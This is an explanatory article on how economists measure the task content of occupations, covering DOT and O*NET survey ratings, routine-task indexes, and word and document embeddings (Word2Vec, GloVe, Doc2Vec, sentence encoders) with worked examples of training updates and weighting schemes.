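# Measuring what jobs involve with word and document embeddings, and how the results compare with surveys and expert ratings

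## What is the task content of an occupation, and how do surveys measure it?

The task content of an occupation is the set of tasks its workers do and how much each one matters. Economists use it to study how technology changes work, because a machine usually takes over or speeds up particular tasks rather than the whole job. Most use government databases in which workers and trained analysts have scored each occupation on fixed scales. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have instead computed their measures from embeddings of task lists, job advertisements and patents. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, and texts used in similar ways get similar lists.

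An occupation here means a class of similar jobs with its own code in the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which US statistical agencies share. The first two of the code's six digits give the broad group. For example, 43-3031 is bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, within office and administrative support (43). A task is a unit of work activity that produces output, such as reconciling a bank statement. A skill is a worker's capacity to perform tasks, such as arithmetic. One skill can be used in many tasks, so a list of the skills in a workforce doesn't show which parts of the work a given machine could do.

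### From education levels to tasks

By the end of the 1990s, many studies had found that the firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college-educated workers, a pattern economists called skill-biased technical change. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, objected that this term only labels the correlation without explaining what computers do that makes educated workers more valuable. They looked for the explanation in job tasks.

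They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. Their model combines routine labor (L_R), nonroutine labor (L_N) and computer capital (C) to produce output Q:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The formula adds L_R to C, so one unit of computing replaces exactly one unit of routine labor, and the routine wage must fall with the price of computing. Nonroutine labor multiplies that sum, so cheaper computing makes nonroutine work more productive and raises its relative pay. Some workers then move from routine to nonroutine tasks, and educated workers gain because they have the advantage in nonroutine tasks.

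Testing this required task scores for every occupation over several decades. Autor and colleagues took them from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT). The US Department of Labor first issued the DOT in 1939 to help public employment offices place job seekers, and last revised it in 1991. Department examiners observed workplaces and followed a handbook to score more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 dimensions, including training time, physical demands, and the aptitudes and temperaments a worker needs. The economists averaged these scores within about 450 census occupations and picked one variable for each of five task categories.

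| Task category | Example | DOT variable |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Solving a novel problem | Quantitative reasoning requirements |
| Nonroutine interactive | Managing other people's work | Direction, control and planning of activities |
| Routine cognitive | Bookkeeping | Adaptability to set limits, tolerances or standards |
| Routine manual | Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line | Finger dexterity |
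| Nonroutine manual | Driving through city traffic | Eye-hand-foot coordination |

The two outer columns correspond only loosely. Finger dexterity is a worker's ability, and surgeons need it as much as assemblers do, even though surgery is not routine work. Economists who say they measure tasks have often measured worker requirements and inferred the tasks from them.

Even so, the scores predicted computer use, which is not part of the DOT. Industries whose share of routine tasks was ten points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997, although routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation among the 140 industries. Between 1970 and 1998, the average American job moved down 8.7 percentiles of the 1960 distribution on the routine cognitive scale and up 11.5 on the nonroutine interactive scale. Autor and colleagues used percentiles because DOT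 scores have no natural unit, so a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much.

They also acknowledged that the DOT undersampled service occupations, defined some of its constructs imprecisely and left out important skills. The boundaries between their categories depend on the technology of the time. City driving and reading the handwriting on a check were both nonroutine in 2003, and machines now do both. A routineness score therefore measures how susceptible work is to software that follows rules, and is a much weaker measure of how susceptible it is to software that learns from examples.

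### How O*NET works

The Department of Labor replaced the DOT with O*NET, the Occupational Information Network. Analysts supplied the data for the first version, and surveys of workers and occupation experts have updated it since, according to *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*, a guide on Oregon's labor-market website. A framework called the content model organizes the database into six groups, with 277 descriptors in total, according to *Summary Brief ONET* (2020). Three groups describe the worker: characteristics such as abilities and interests, requirements such as skills and knowledge, and experience. The other three describe the job: occupational requirements, workforce characteristics and information specific to the occupation.

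The task statements belong to that last group. Each is a sentence tied to one occupation, such as "Reconcile records of bank transactions" for bookkeeping clerks. Version 30.2, from February 2026, has 923 occupations with full data and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. The standard descriptors instead give every occupation a number on the same items. Economists have mostly built their indexes from these numbers, while the embedding methods start from the task statements.

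Most O*NET ratings use two scales, importance and level. The importance scale has fixed labels and runs from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important"). The level scale runs from 0 to 7 and measures how much of an attribute the job needs, with examples to guide the rater. For oral comprehension, the National Center for O*NET Development's *O*NET Data Dictionary 30.2* (2026) places understanding a television commercial at 2, a coach's instructions at 4 and a lecture on advanced physics at 6.

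Workers rate tasks through a separate procedure. They first mark whether they do a task. If they do, they rate its importance, and they rate its frequency on a seven-point scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task is core if at least 67% of respondents do it and its mean importance is 3 or higher. All other tasks are supplemental.

O*NET is only partly expert-coded, though researchers often describe it that way. According to its data dictionary, eight trained analysts score each occupation's skills and abilities. Workers in the occupation, whom O*NET calls incumbents, supply most of the ratings for tasks, knowledge, work activities, work context and education; for some occupations, a panel of occupational experts answers in their place. The next edition, *O*NET Data Dictionary 30.3* (2026), splits the skills file into essential and transferable skills, and analysts still rate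 both. An index made from abilities therefore relies on analysts' judgment, while one made from work activities relies mostly on workers' reports about their own jobs.

The published margins of error mean different things for analysts' ratings and workers' ratings. For farm equipment mechanics, all eight analysts rated the importance of reading comprehension at exactly 3, so the standard error is zero. That figure measures agreement among eight people with similar training, who could all be wrong in the same way. The importance of law and government to medical laboratory technologists, 2.52, comes from 28 workers' ratings and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.93 to 3.11. These ratings vary because the workers and their jobs differ, and because people use the scale differently.

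O*NET has recently added AI as a third source of ratings. In version 30.2, occupational interest scores come from machine learning with expert review, and work style scores, which cover traits such as innovation, come from a combination of AI and experts. O*NET now also lists natural language processing and employers' job postings among its data sources. These changes complicate tests of text-based measures. If an embedding-based measure agrees with O*NET interest scores, part of the agreement may come from two algorithms having processed similar text.

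### One index, worked through

O*NET has no descriptor for routineness. Its developers wanted it to support career guidance, and they borrowed from vocational psychology. For work values, the prototype team drew on a questionnaire that describes occupations by 21 "need-reinforcers", according to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010). Economists therefore have to build their own measures from the existing descriptors. The most widely used measures come from a 2011 handbook chapter by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who built composites that roughly match the five categories of 2003. Their routine cognitive index combines the importance of repeating the same tasks, the importance of being exact or accurate, and how structured the work is.

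O*NET OnLine's profile *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, for example, gives the larger response shares for each item but omits the small ones, so each mean can only be calculated as a range. The third item now measures workers' freedom to determine their tasks, priorities and goals. More freedom means less structure, so the calculation reverses this item's score by subtracting its mean from 6.

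| Item | Published responses (value on the 1–5 scale) | Mean | Value in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same tasks | 68% (5), 29% (4) | 4.59–4.65 | 4.59–4.65 |
| Being exact or accurate | 81% (5) | 4.24–4.81 | 4.24–4.81 |
| Freedom to determine tasks | 35% (5), 34% (4), 22% (2) | 3.64–3.82 | 2.18–2.36 |
| Average of the three | | | 3.67–3.94 |

In the first row, for example, 0.68 × 5 + 0.29 × 4 comes to 4.56. The remaining 3% of workers must have answered 1, 2 or 3, which adds between 0.03 and 0.09.

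The same profile has the ratings needed to calculate the nonroutine analytic composite exactly. The importance ratings, rescaled from 1-to-5 to 0-to-100, are 53 for analyzing data, 36 for thinking creatively and 44 for interpreting information for others. Their average is 44.3, or 2.77 on the original scale. Clerks thus score higher on the routine items than on the analytic ones, as expected.

These raw averages are not yet the index. Acemoglu and Autor first standardize each item across occupations, subtracting the mean over all occupations and dividing by the standard deviation:

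z = (occupation's score − mean of all occupations) / standard deviation.

They then add the three z-scores and standardize the sum. Standardizing matters because workers in most jobs tend to call accuracy important. If the average occupation scored 4.2 on that item, a clerk's 4.5 would be unremarkable. The standardized index gives an occupation's position relative to other occupations, so it can change when the others do.

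The choice of items matters at least as much. On the third item, 69% of the clerks report some or a lot of freedom to set their tasks, which lowers their index, although the textbook example suggests their work is rule-bound. Deming (2015) instead measured routine intensity with two O*NET questions, one on repetition and one on how automated the job is. On the second, 35% of bookkeeping clerks answer that their job is not automated at all, and the mean is only 2.34 out of 5. Both measures are called "routine", but an occupation can rank quite differently on them.

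### Where the surveys fall short

The level scale is hard for raters to use. To rate a mechanic's oral comprehension, a rater has to decide whether following a customer's account of a fault is closer to following a coach's instructions or a physics lecture, and two sensible people could differ by a point or more. O*NET also introduced new anchor examples in October 2024, so a change in a level score across that date may reflect the new wording rather than a change in the job. The importance scale avoids this problem, but each respondent has to decide what its labels mean.

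O*NET's main revision comes once a year, and version 31.0, current in late 2026, lists changes to 208 occupations. At that pace, a full round of all 923 takes more than four years. Parts of every profile do change each year, and job titles and software are updated more often, but a single release still mixes new ratings with old ones. In a comparison of two releases, many occupations will therefore look unchanged only because nobody has surveyed them again. Autor and colleagues judged O*NET unsuitable for studying change over time and stayed with the DOT, but later evidence suggests that the DOT's examiners also barely rescored many occupations between editions.

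Averaging hides more than either of these, at least for questions about technology. O*NET folds some 55,000 job titles into about 900 profiles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that accounting clerks at larger companies tend to have more specialized tasks, and that duties differ between beginners and experienced clerks, yet all of them share one profile. In that profile, preparing payroll scores 93 out of 100 for importance but counts as supplemental, which under O*NET's rule means that fewer than 67% of the clerks do it. When asked how much of their time they spend handling objects, tools or controls, 34% of the clerks answer "continually or almost continually", 20% "more than half the time" and 46% "never". The mean is 2.96, or about half the time, an answer that practically none of them gave. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), the program's filing on the survey's sampling, explains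 that the estimates should help users tell occupations apart and need not capture every difference between jobs in different industries.

The surveys also measure poorly how much each task matters in an occupation, which is half of what task content means. Workers report how often they do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, convert the frequency answers into yearly counts, with 260 for "daily" and 2,080 for "hourly or more", and divide each task's count by the total for the occupation. The three most frequent tasks then make up about 31% of the work in an average occupation. These shares are shares of time only if every task takes equally long. Under that assumption, a daily two-minute log entry gets the same share as a daily four-hour audit, and a long quarterly report gets almost none. Simple averages over tasks also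 ignore duration and are cruder still, because they give an hourly task and a yearly one equal weight.

Much of the recent interest in task content comes from questions about automation. To study these questions, researchers also need the concept of exposure, which is the extent to which a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that exposure is not a forecast of job loss or wages, or a record of adoption.

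O*NET measures how automated a job already is, but not its exposure, meaning how much of the work a new machine could do. Because the two can differ greatly, researchers have to supplement the survey data with either judgments by people (or, lately, a language model) about which tasks a technology can handle, or a comparison of the task descriptions with text describing the technology. The following sections cover whether embeddings built from such text capture what jobs involve, and their exposure to automation in particular, better than surveys and expert ratings do.

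## How do Word2Vec and Doc2Vec turn text into numbers?

To compare a task description with another text, a researcher needs a number for how similar the two are. The simplest method is to count shared words, but this often misses similarities in meaning. "Reconcile records of bank transactions" shares no words with "match ledger entries against account statements", although a bookkeeper would read them as nearly the same duty. *Measuring Document Similarity With Weighted Averages of Word Embeddings* (Seegmiller, Papanikolaou and Schmidt, 2022) gives another example, in which word counting finds no similarity between a document containing "dog" and "cat" and one containing "puppy" and "kitten".

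Embeddings rely on the idea that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Zellig Harris proposed this idea, now called the distributional hypothesis, in 1954. The lecture slides *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2022) illustrate it with "oculist" and "eye-doctor", which both tend to occur near words like "eye" and "examined". In job text, "bookkeeper" and "accountant" both occur near "ledger" and "invoices", so a program can infer from text alone that the two are related.

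### Predicting words from their neighbors

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposed two simple neural networks, now known together as Word2Vec. Newer methods have since overtaken them, but many labor studies still use them. Both networks start by giving every word in the vocabulary a vector of random numbers. They then move through the text word by word, adjusting the numbers so that the vectors better predict which words occur together.

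The context of a word is the words within a window of a few words on each side. With a window of two, the context of "bank" in "Reconcile records of bank transactions" is "records", "of" and "transactions". The continuous bag-of-words design (CBOW) averages the vectors of these three words and uses the average to predict "bank". It is called a "bag" because averaging discards the order of the words. Skip-gram does the reverse, using the vector for "bank" to predict each of the three neighbors separately, so the same position in the text yields three training examples instead of one.

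Mikolov and colleagues trained both designs on the same 320 million words and tested them on analogies. Skip-gram was correct on 55% of the questions about meaning, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and CBOW on 24%. On questions about grammar, such as "great" to "greater", CBOW was correct on 64% and Skip-gram on 59%.

Each word has two vectors in these networks, an input vector v for predicting other words and an output vector u for being predicted. Researchers usually keep only the input vectors. In skip-gram, the probability that word c appears near word w is

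p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_x exp(u_x · v_w).

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum in the denominator runs over every word x in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add to one. Vocabularies often have between 100,000 and 10 million words, which makes this sum too slow to compute for every training example.

### Negative sampling, with one update worked by hand

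Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the slow sum with a much easier problem, telling real pairs of neighboring words from random ones. For each real pair, the program draws k "noise" words at random from the vocabulary and tries to increase

log σ(u_c · v_w) + log σ(−u_1 · v_w) + … + log σ(−u_k · v_w).

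Here v_w is the input vector of the current word, u_c is the output vector of its real neighbor, and u_1 to u_k are the output vectors of the noise words. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability. The first term increases with the real pair's dot product, and the others increase as the dot products with the noise words decrease. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 noise words work well on small datasets and 2 to 5 are enough on large ones.

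The program makes two adjustments for very common words. It draws noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 100 times as common as another is drawn only about 32 times as often. It also deletes frequent words from the training text at random, with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold of about 0.00001. If "of" made up 1% of the text, it would lose about 97% of its occurrences.

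To see one update, suppose each vector has two entries and k is 1. The real pair is "bank" and "transactions", and the noise word is "patients".

| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" (input) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.389, 0.456) |
| "transactions" (output) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.620, 0.540) |
| "patients" (output) | (1.0, −0.5) | (0.813, −0.562) |

The dot product of "bank" and "transactions" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, and σ(0.4) = 0.599. The model thus gives the real pair a 59.9% chance of being real, which is 0.401 too low. For "bank" and "patients" the dot product is 0.5 and the probability 0.622, which is 0.622 too high, since the right answer is zero. Each error sets the size of a push. The vector for "bank" moves toward "transactions" by 0.401 times that word's vector and away from "patients" by 0.622 times that word's vector, and a learning rate scales both moves. With a learning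 rate of 0.5,

new v = (0.6, 0.2) + 0.5 × [0.401 × (0.5, 0.5) − 0.622 × (1.0, −0.5)] = (0.389, 0.456).

The same rule moves the output vector for "transactions" toward the old vector for "bank" and the output vector for "patients" away from it. Afterwards, the model gives the real pair a probability of 0.620 and the false one 0.515. This example uses a large learning rate to make the movement visible. Mikolov and colleagues started theirs at 0.025 and lowered it toward zero during training.

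Like "bank", "account" occurs near "transactions", so its input vector moves toward the same output vector. After many updates, the vectors for "bank" and "account" end up close together, even though the procedure never compares the two words directly.

### GloVe

Other methods reach similar vectors by counting. According to the survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018), skip-gram itself amounts to compressing a large table that records, for each pair of words, how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from the counts openly. Their method chooses vectors to minimize

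Σ_i Σ_j f(X_ij) × (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)².

X_ij is the number of times word j occurs near word i, w_i and w̃_j are the two words' vectors, and b_i and b̃_j are constants that account for how common each word is. The vectors and constants are estimated by weighted least squares, with log counts as the outcome. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair that occurs together 10 times gets a weight of 0.18, and a pair that never occurs together gets a weight of zero.

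GloVe's formula is based on the idea that ratios of co-occurrence separate meanings better than raw counts do. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". "Water" was almost equally likely to appear near either, so it does little to distinguish them. Several labor studies, including Seegmiller and colleagues', use GloVe vectors, partly because anyone can download them ready-made.

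### Doc2Vec

An occupation's task list is a document, but word vectors represent only individual words. One solution, covered in the next section, is to average the vectors of a document's words. Le and Mikolov (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, instead gave each document its own vector and trained it alongside the word vectors. Their method, which they called Paragraph Vector but most users know as Doc2Vec, has two forms.

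In the distributed memory form (PV-DM), the network predicts the next word from the few words before it and the document's vector. Many words could follow "prepare monthly", but if the document is a bookkeeper's task list, "statements" is a better guess than "menus". Training stores this kind of information in the document vector. The network uses the same document vector for every window in a document, and all documents share the word vectors.

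The distributed bag-of-words form (PV-DBOW) predicts words sampled from the document using only the document vector, without neighboring words. The worked example above becomes a PV-DBOW update if a vector for the bookkeeping clerks' task list replaces the vector for "bank". PV-DBOW ignores word order. Its basic version also learns no input vectors for words, so a researcher can compare documents with each other but not with single words.

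Le and Mikolov recommended joining the two vectors end to end. When they were used to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, the joined vectors gave an error rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.9% for averaged word vectors. The gain might be smaller for task lists, because most of their information is in the nouns and verbs, while opinions depend heavily on how words combine, as in "not good".

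Doc2Vec has no vector for a document that was not in its training data, such as a new job advertisement. To infer one, the program starts with a random vector and adjusts it step by step to predict the document's words as well as possible, keeping everything it learned in training fixed. It ignores words missing from the training vocabulary, so someone who trains Doc2Vec on task lists and then infers vectors for patents will lose much of the patents' technical vocabulary.

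### Cosine similarity

Once two texts have vectors, the usual score for how alike they are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that "reconcile" has the vector (3, 4), "audit" has (4, 3) and "weld" has (4, −3). All three have length 5. The cosine of "reconcile" and "audit" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the cosine of "reconcile" and "weld" is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Doubling a vector to (6, 8) changes none of its scores, because only direction counts.

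The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Seegmiller and colleagues note that scores between document vectors made from word embeddings are nearly always positive, because the vectors tend to share some common components. A score of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how other pairs score. If most score 0.3, it indicates relatively high similarity. This is why many studies use ranks or set low scores to zero.

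### Choosing between pretrained and job-trained vectors

A researcher can download vectors that someone else trained on news or web pages, or train new ones on job text. Downloaded vectors reflect billions of words of ordinary usage. Seegmiller and colleagues prefer them for comparing unlike documents, such as task lists and patents, because vectors fitted to one kind of document can generalize poorly to another. But downloaded vectors may lack job-market terms or recent words. The 2014 GloVe vectors, for example, have no entry for "covid", which *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) cites as a reason for training new ones.

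Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues (2024), in *SKILLMATCH*, measured how much job-specific training helps. To build a benchmark, they searched nearly 32 million US job advertisements for phrases like "experience with platforms such as", which employers use to list skills they consider interchangeable, and had a language model extract the skills. Two skills, such as HTML and CSS or grammar and spelling, count as related if they appear together in these lists at least three times and if at least 25% of each skill's appearances include the other. The benchmark has 1,000 related pairs and 1,000 random ones.

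Decorte and colleagues scored each method on two measures. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well cosine similarity separates related pairs from random ones, where 1 is perfect separation and about 0.5 is what guessing would get. The mean reciprocal rank measures how high a skill's true partner ranks among all the other skills. It is 1 if the partner always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

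| Method | Separation, general text | Separation, job text | Rank score, general text | Rank score, job text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.187 | 0.300 |
| fastText | 0.913 | 0.941 | 0.262 | 0.325 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.876 | 0.969 | 0.145 | 0.357 |

FastText extends Word2Vec by building each word's vector from fragments of its spelling, so it can handle words that weren't in its training data. Sentence-BERT is a sentence encoder, which the end of this section explains. Every method did better after training on job advertisements. Much of Word2Vec's gain came from covering more of the skill phrases. The general model had no vector for 193 of them, while the model trained on 755,000 advertisements lacked only 36. The test favors models trained on job advertisements because its pairs come from the same kind of text. Random pairs are also easy to reject, so separation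 looks nearly perfect even though the ranks are mediocre.

Anyone who trains vectors also has to choose settings, and no theory determines the right ones. Colombo, D'Amico and colleagues (2026), in *VEUCTOR*, tried them systematically, training fastText on more than 4.5 million online job advertisements from the 27 EU countries and the UK. For each country they tested every combination of:

- vectors with 50, 100 or 300 entries
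- 10, 50 or 100 passes through the text
- skip-gram or CBOW
- with or without hierarchical softmax, another shortcut around the slow sum
- learning rates of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1

That makes 108 models per country and 3,024 in total, which took 142 machine-days to train.

Each model was graded against ESCO, the European Commission's classification of occupations and skills. Two occupations are similar in ESCO if a small category contains both. Their similarity score is roughly −log(p), where p is the shared category's share of all entries. A category with 1% of the entries gives a score of 4.6, and one with half of them gives 0.7. The model selected for each country was the one whose cosine similarities had the highest rank correlation with these scores across all pairs of occupations.

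No combination of settings was best in every country. Skip-gram produced the best model in 18 countries, and the best settings on average were skip-gram with 300 entries, 50 passes, no hierarchical softmax and the lowest learning rate. Even the best models correlated only weakly with ESCO. The best UK model reached a correlation of 0.269, and some countries' worst models had negative correlations. The vectors may be missing real structure, or ESCO may not match the labor market, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone. A possible mismatch is that ESCO puts data engineers in the same group as data scientists, although Colombo and colleagues argue that data engineers often do work closer to that of database designers.

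The UK model also beat four pretrained sentence encoders, the best of which scored 0.246. This margin is weak evidence, because the UK model was the best of 108 on the same test used for the comparison, while each encoder was tried only three times. A second check supports fastText more strongly. Colombo and colleagues used each model to measure how varied the skills in each occupation were, then predicted average advertised wages from that measure. The best fastText models explained 21.6% of the variation in wages, the worst 18.0%, and the encoders about 14%.

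Choosing a model by its agreement with ESCO makes it harder to tell whether text measures jobs better than experts do. Experts built ESCO, so this method favors vectors that group occupations as those experts did. If the vectors later match expert ratings, the match is not fully independent evidence.

How much the choice matters seems to depend on how the vectors are used. Colombo and colleagues found that their best and worst models gave significantly different pictures of the skills in an occupation. But Seegmiller and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Elliott Ash and Stephen Hansen in which different ways of averaging word vectors gave highly correlated similarity scores for companies' risk disclosures, though Doc2Vec's scores agreed with them less. Averaging over a long document probably cancels out more of the differences between sets of word vectors than averaging over a short skill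 phrase does.

### Limits of word vectors

Word2Vec and GloVe give each spelling one vector, even when it has several uses. "Records" is a noun in a bookkeeper's task list and a verb in a sound engineer's, so its vector blends both uses, weighted toward the more common one in the training text. Phrases are a related problem because the meaning of "accounts payable" is not just the meanings of its two words combined. Mikolov and colleagues found word pairs that occur together unusually often and treated each pair as one word, and Colombo and colleagues did something similar with their advertisements.

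Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors. "Hire" and "dismiss" both occur near "staff" and "manager", so training moves their vectors closer together. Carlson and colleagues' tests give indirect evidence of the problem. They compared the 300-entry GloVe vectors of 2014 with human judgments of word pairs. The correlation was 0.74 when people had rated how related the words were, but only 0.37 when they had rated how similar the words were in meaning. Carlson and colleagues' new vectors did no better, at 0.69 and 0.34. This is a serious weakness for studies of automation, because a text about a machine that replaces inspectors and one about a machine that assists them will use mostly the same words.

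Small collections of text give poor vectors. Mikolov and colleagues answered 45.9% of analogy questions correctly using 300-entry CBOW vectors trained on 783 million words, but only 23.2% when the vectors were trained on 24 million words. Even at twenty words each, O*NET's 18,796 task statements would contain fewer than 400,000 words, less than a sixtieth of the smaller corpus. Doc2Vec also needs enough text in each document to fit that document's vector. Le and Mikolov used 400-entry document vectors, and an occupation with twenty statements of twenty words would have just 400 words to fit one to.

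Results also vary from one training run to the next, because the starting values and the noise words are random. Vectors from separate runs can't be mixed, since the axes have no fixed meaning. Similarities within a run are more stable. According to Seegmiller and colleagues, retraining GloVe on the same data changes the vectors but leaves the distances between words very similar. There is less reason to expect this with a small corpus. With Doc2Vec, inferring a vector for the same new document twice can also give two different results. Careful researchers therefore train several models, average their similarity scores and report how much the scores differ.

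### Sentence encoders

Sentence encoders remove several of these limits. The best known, Sentence-BERT, which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych introduced in 2019, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The network splits a sentence into words and word fragments, gives each a starting vector, and then recalculates every vector several times using the others in the sentence. As a result, "bank" gets a different vector next to "transactions" than next to "river". Sentence encoders often then average these vectors into one for the whole sentence.

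Training uses pairs of texts that belong together, more than a billion of them for the general version that Decorte and colleagues tested. A typical objective, which De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte (2025), in *Unified Work Embeddings*, adapt to job data, is to minimize

−log [exp(s(q, y⁺)/τ) / Σ_y exp(s(q, y)/τ)].

Here s is the similarity of two text vectors, y⁺ is the true partner of text q, and the sum covers all candidate partners in the current batch. τ controls how sharply the loss penalizes wrong candidates whose vectors are similar to q's. The formula has the same form as skip-gram's probability, with whole texts in place of words.

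A sentence encoder accounts for word sense and word order, and can handle unfamiliar words by breaking them into fragments. Because it is already trained, a researcher with a small collection of task statements can use it directly. Its weights are fixed, so it gives the same sentence the same vector every time, without Doc2Vec's inference step.

Sentence-BERT has more trouble with short phrases. In the SkillMatch results above, the general version ranked skills worse than general Word2Vec did, and Decorte and colleagues suspect that training on full sentences is part of the reason. Larger encoders have since improved on this. When De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte retested the SkillMatch pairs with a different ranking setup, the general encoder Qwen3 scored 10.4 out of 100 with 0.6 billion parameters and 13.0 with 8 billion. Their own much smaller job-trained model scored 10.4, but it averaged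 40.2 across six kinds of job-related task, compared with 35.8 for the largest Qwen3.

*WorkRB* (De Lange, Deniz and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results, from a benchmark that covers up to 28 languages. An encoder trained on job data scored 25.6 at matching job titles to standard occupations, about twice the smallest Qwen3 model's 12.5, but it scored lower than that model at finding candidates for a project (43.4 against 50.4). Keyword matching averaged 14.7 over all the tasks, about half of either encoder's average.

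Both kinds of encoder also learn associations unrelated to tasks. De Lange and colleagues found statistically significant associations between occupations and gender in both their job-trained model and the general model it was built on. On a test using ESCO's engineering and creative arts occupations, training on job data made the association stronger. Two occupations can therefore get similar vectors partly because the same kinds of people hold them, even when the tasks differ.

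## How is a whole occupation given one vector?

Word2Vec and GloVe give each word a vector, but to compare occupations, researchers need one vector for each occupation's whole list of about 20 task statements. Most take some kind of average. They differ in how they weight each word or task, and the weighting can determine which occupations look alike.

### Ways to combine the text

The simplest method averages the vectors of all the words in an occupation's task statements. Researchers usually first delete stop words, such as "of" and "the", and reduce the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "records" and "recording" both become "record". Every remaining word has the same weight, so "maintain", a verb common to many kinds of work, counts as much as "ledger". A 30-word statement also counts three times as much as a 10-word one, even if its task is minor.

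TF-IDF weighting reduces the influence of generic words. The name stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". Seegmiller and colleagues use it to calculate the vector of document i as

X_i = Σ_k TF_ik × IDF_k × x_k,

where x_k is the vector of word k and

- TF_ik = (count of word k in document i) / (number of words in document i)
- IDF_k = log(number of documents / number of documents containing word k).

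A word that occurs in every task list has an IDF of log 1, which is zero, so it drops out. A word in half of them gets 0.69, and a word in one of every hundred gets 4.61. The weights don't add up to one, but this only changes the vector's length, which doesn't affect cosine similarity. When the documents come from two sources, such as task lists and patents, Seegmiller and colleagues calculate the IDF separately within each source. "Invention" then gets little weight in a patent, because nearly every patent contains it.

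Another approach first gives each task statement its own vector, from averaged word vectors or a sentence encoder, and then averages the tasks:

V = Σ_t s_t × v_t,

where v_t is the vector of task t and the weights s_t add up to one. The length of a statement no longer matters, and a researcher can take the weights from survey data. The method occ2vec, which a later section covers, also uses a weighted average. O*NET's importance ratings change the result only modestly, because core tasks all score between 3 and 5, so none can count for more than five thirds of another. Time shares could differ far more. But O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, and the shares that Bouquet and Sheffi derived from its frequency ratings assume that all tasks take equally long.

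With Doc2Vec, the researcher joins all of an occupation's statements into one document, and the program learns a vector for that document directly, without averaging. The researcher doesn't have to choose weights, but longer statements still have more influence because they supply more training examples. The main obstacle is having too little text. Seegmiller and colleagues had about 700 occupation descriptions and expected a Doc2Vec model trained on them to be noisy and to generalize poorly.

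### How the weights change the answer

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose each task statement is a single word. Bookkeeping clerks "record" and "reconcile", while bank tellers "record" and "greet". The vectors are (2, 2) for "record", (4, 0) for "reconcile" and (0, 4) for "greet". Of 1,000 occupations, 500 have "record" in their task lists, 10 have "reconcile" and 10 have "greet". Workers in both occupations rate recording 4.5 for importance and their other task 3.5, and they spend 75% of their time recording.

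| Weights | Clerks' vector | Tellers' vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.60 |
| TF-IDF | (9.90, 0.69) | (0.69, 9.90) | 0.14 |
| Importance | (2.88, 1.13) | (1.13, 2.88) | 0.68 |
| Time share | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | 0.88 |

For the clerks' TF-IDF vector, "record" has a weight of 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35 and "reconcile" has a weight of 0.5 × 4.61 = 2.30. The weighted sum is 0.35 × (2, 2) + 2.30 × (4, 0), or about (9.90, 0.69).

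The same two occupations look nearly unrelated under TF-IDF and nearly identical under time shares. TF-IDF emphasizes what sets an occupation apart, which helps for finding its closest match among hundreds. Time shares emphasize what fills the working day, which is closer to what a study of automation needs. A machine that records payments would do three quarters of the work in both jobs, but TF-IDF would give that task almost no weight because so many other occupations share it.

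### Testing the vectors on job changes

Counting shared words fails when two texts describe similar things in different words. The texts "dog cat" and "puppy kitten" have no words in common, but their averaged word vectors are close because the vector for "dog" is near that for "puppy", and the vector for "cat" is near that for "kitten". Task lists resemble one another in style and vocabulary, so counting should work better for comparing occupations than for comparing task lists with patents.

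Averaging also helps make nearly all the cosines positive, because it keeps the components that word vectors share and partly cancels the differences between individual words. For example, the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) share a large first entry, so their cosine is 24/26, or about 0.92, even though their second entries have opposite signs.

For studies that need most pairs to count as unrelated, Seegmiller and colleagues suggest setting every score below the 80th percentile to zero and rescaling the others:

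adjusted score = (score − 80th percentile) / (highest score − 80th percentile).

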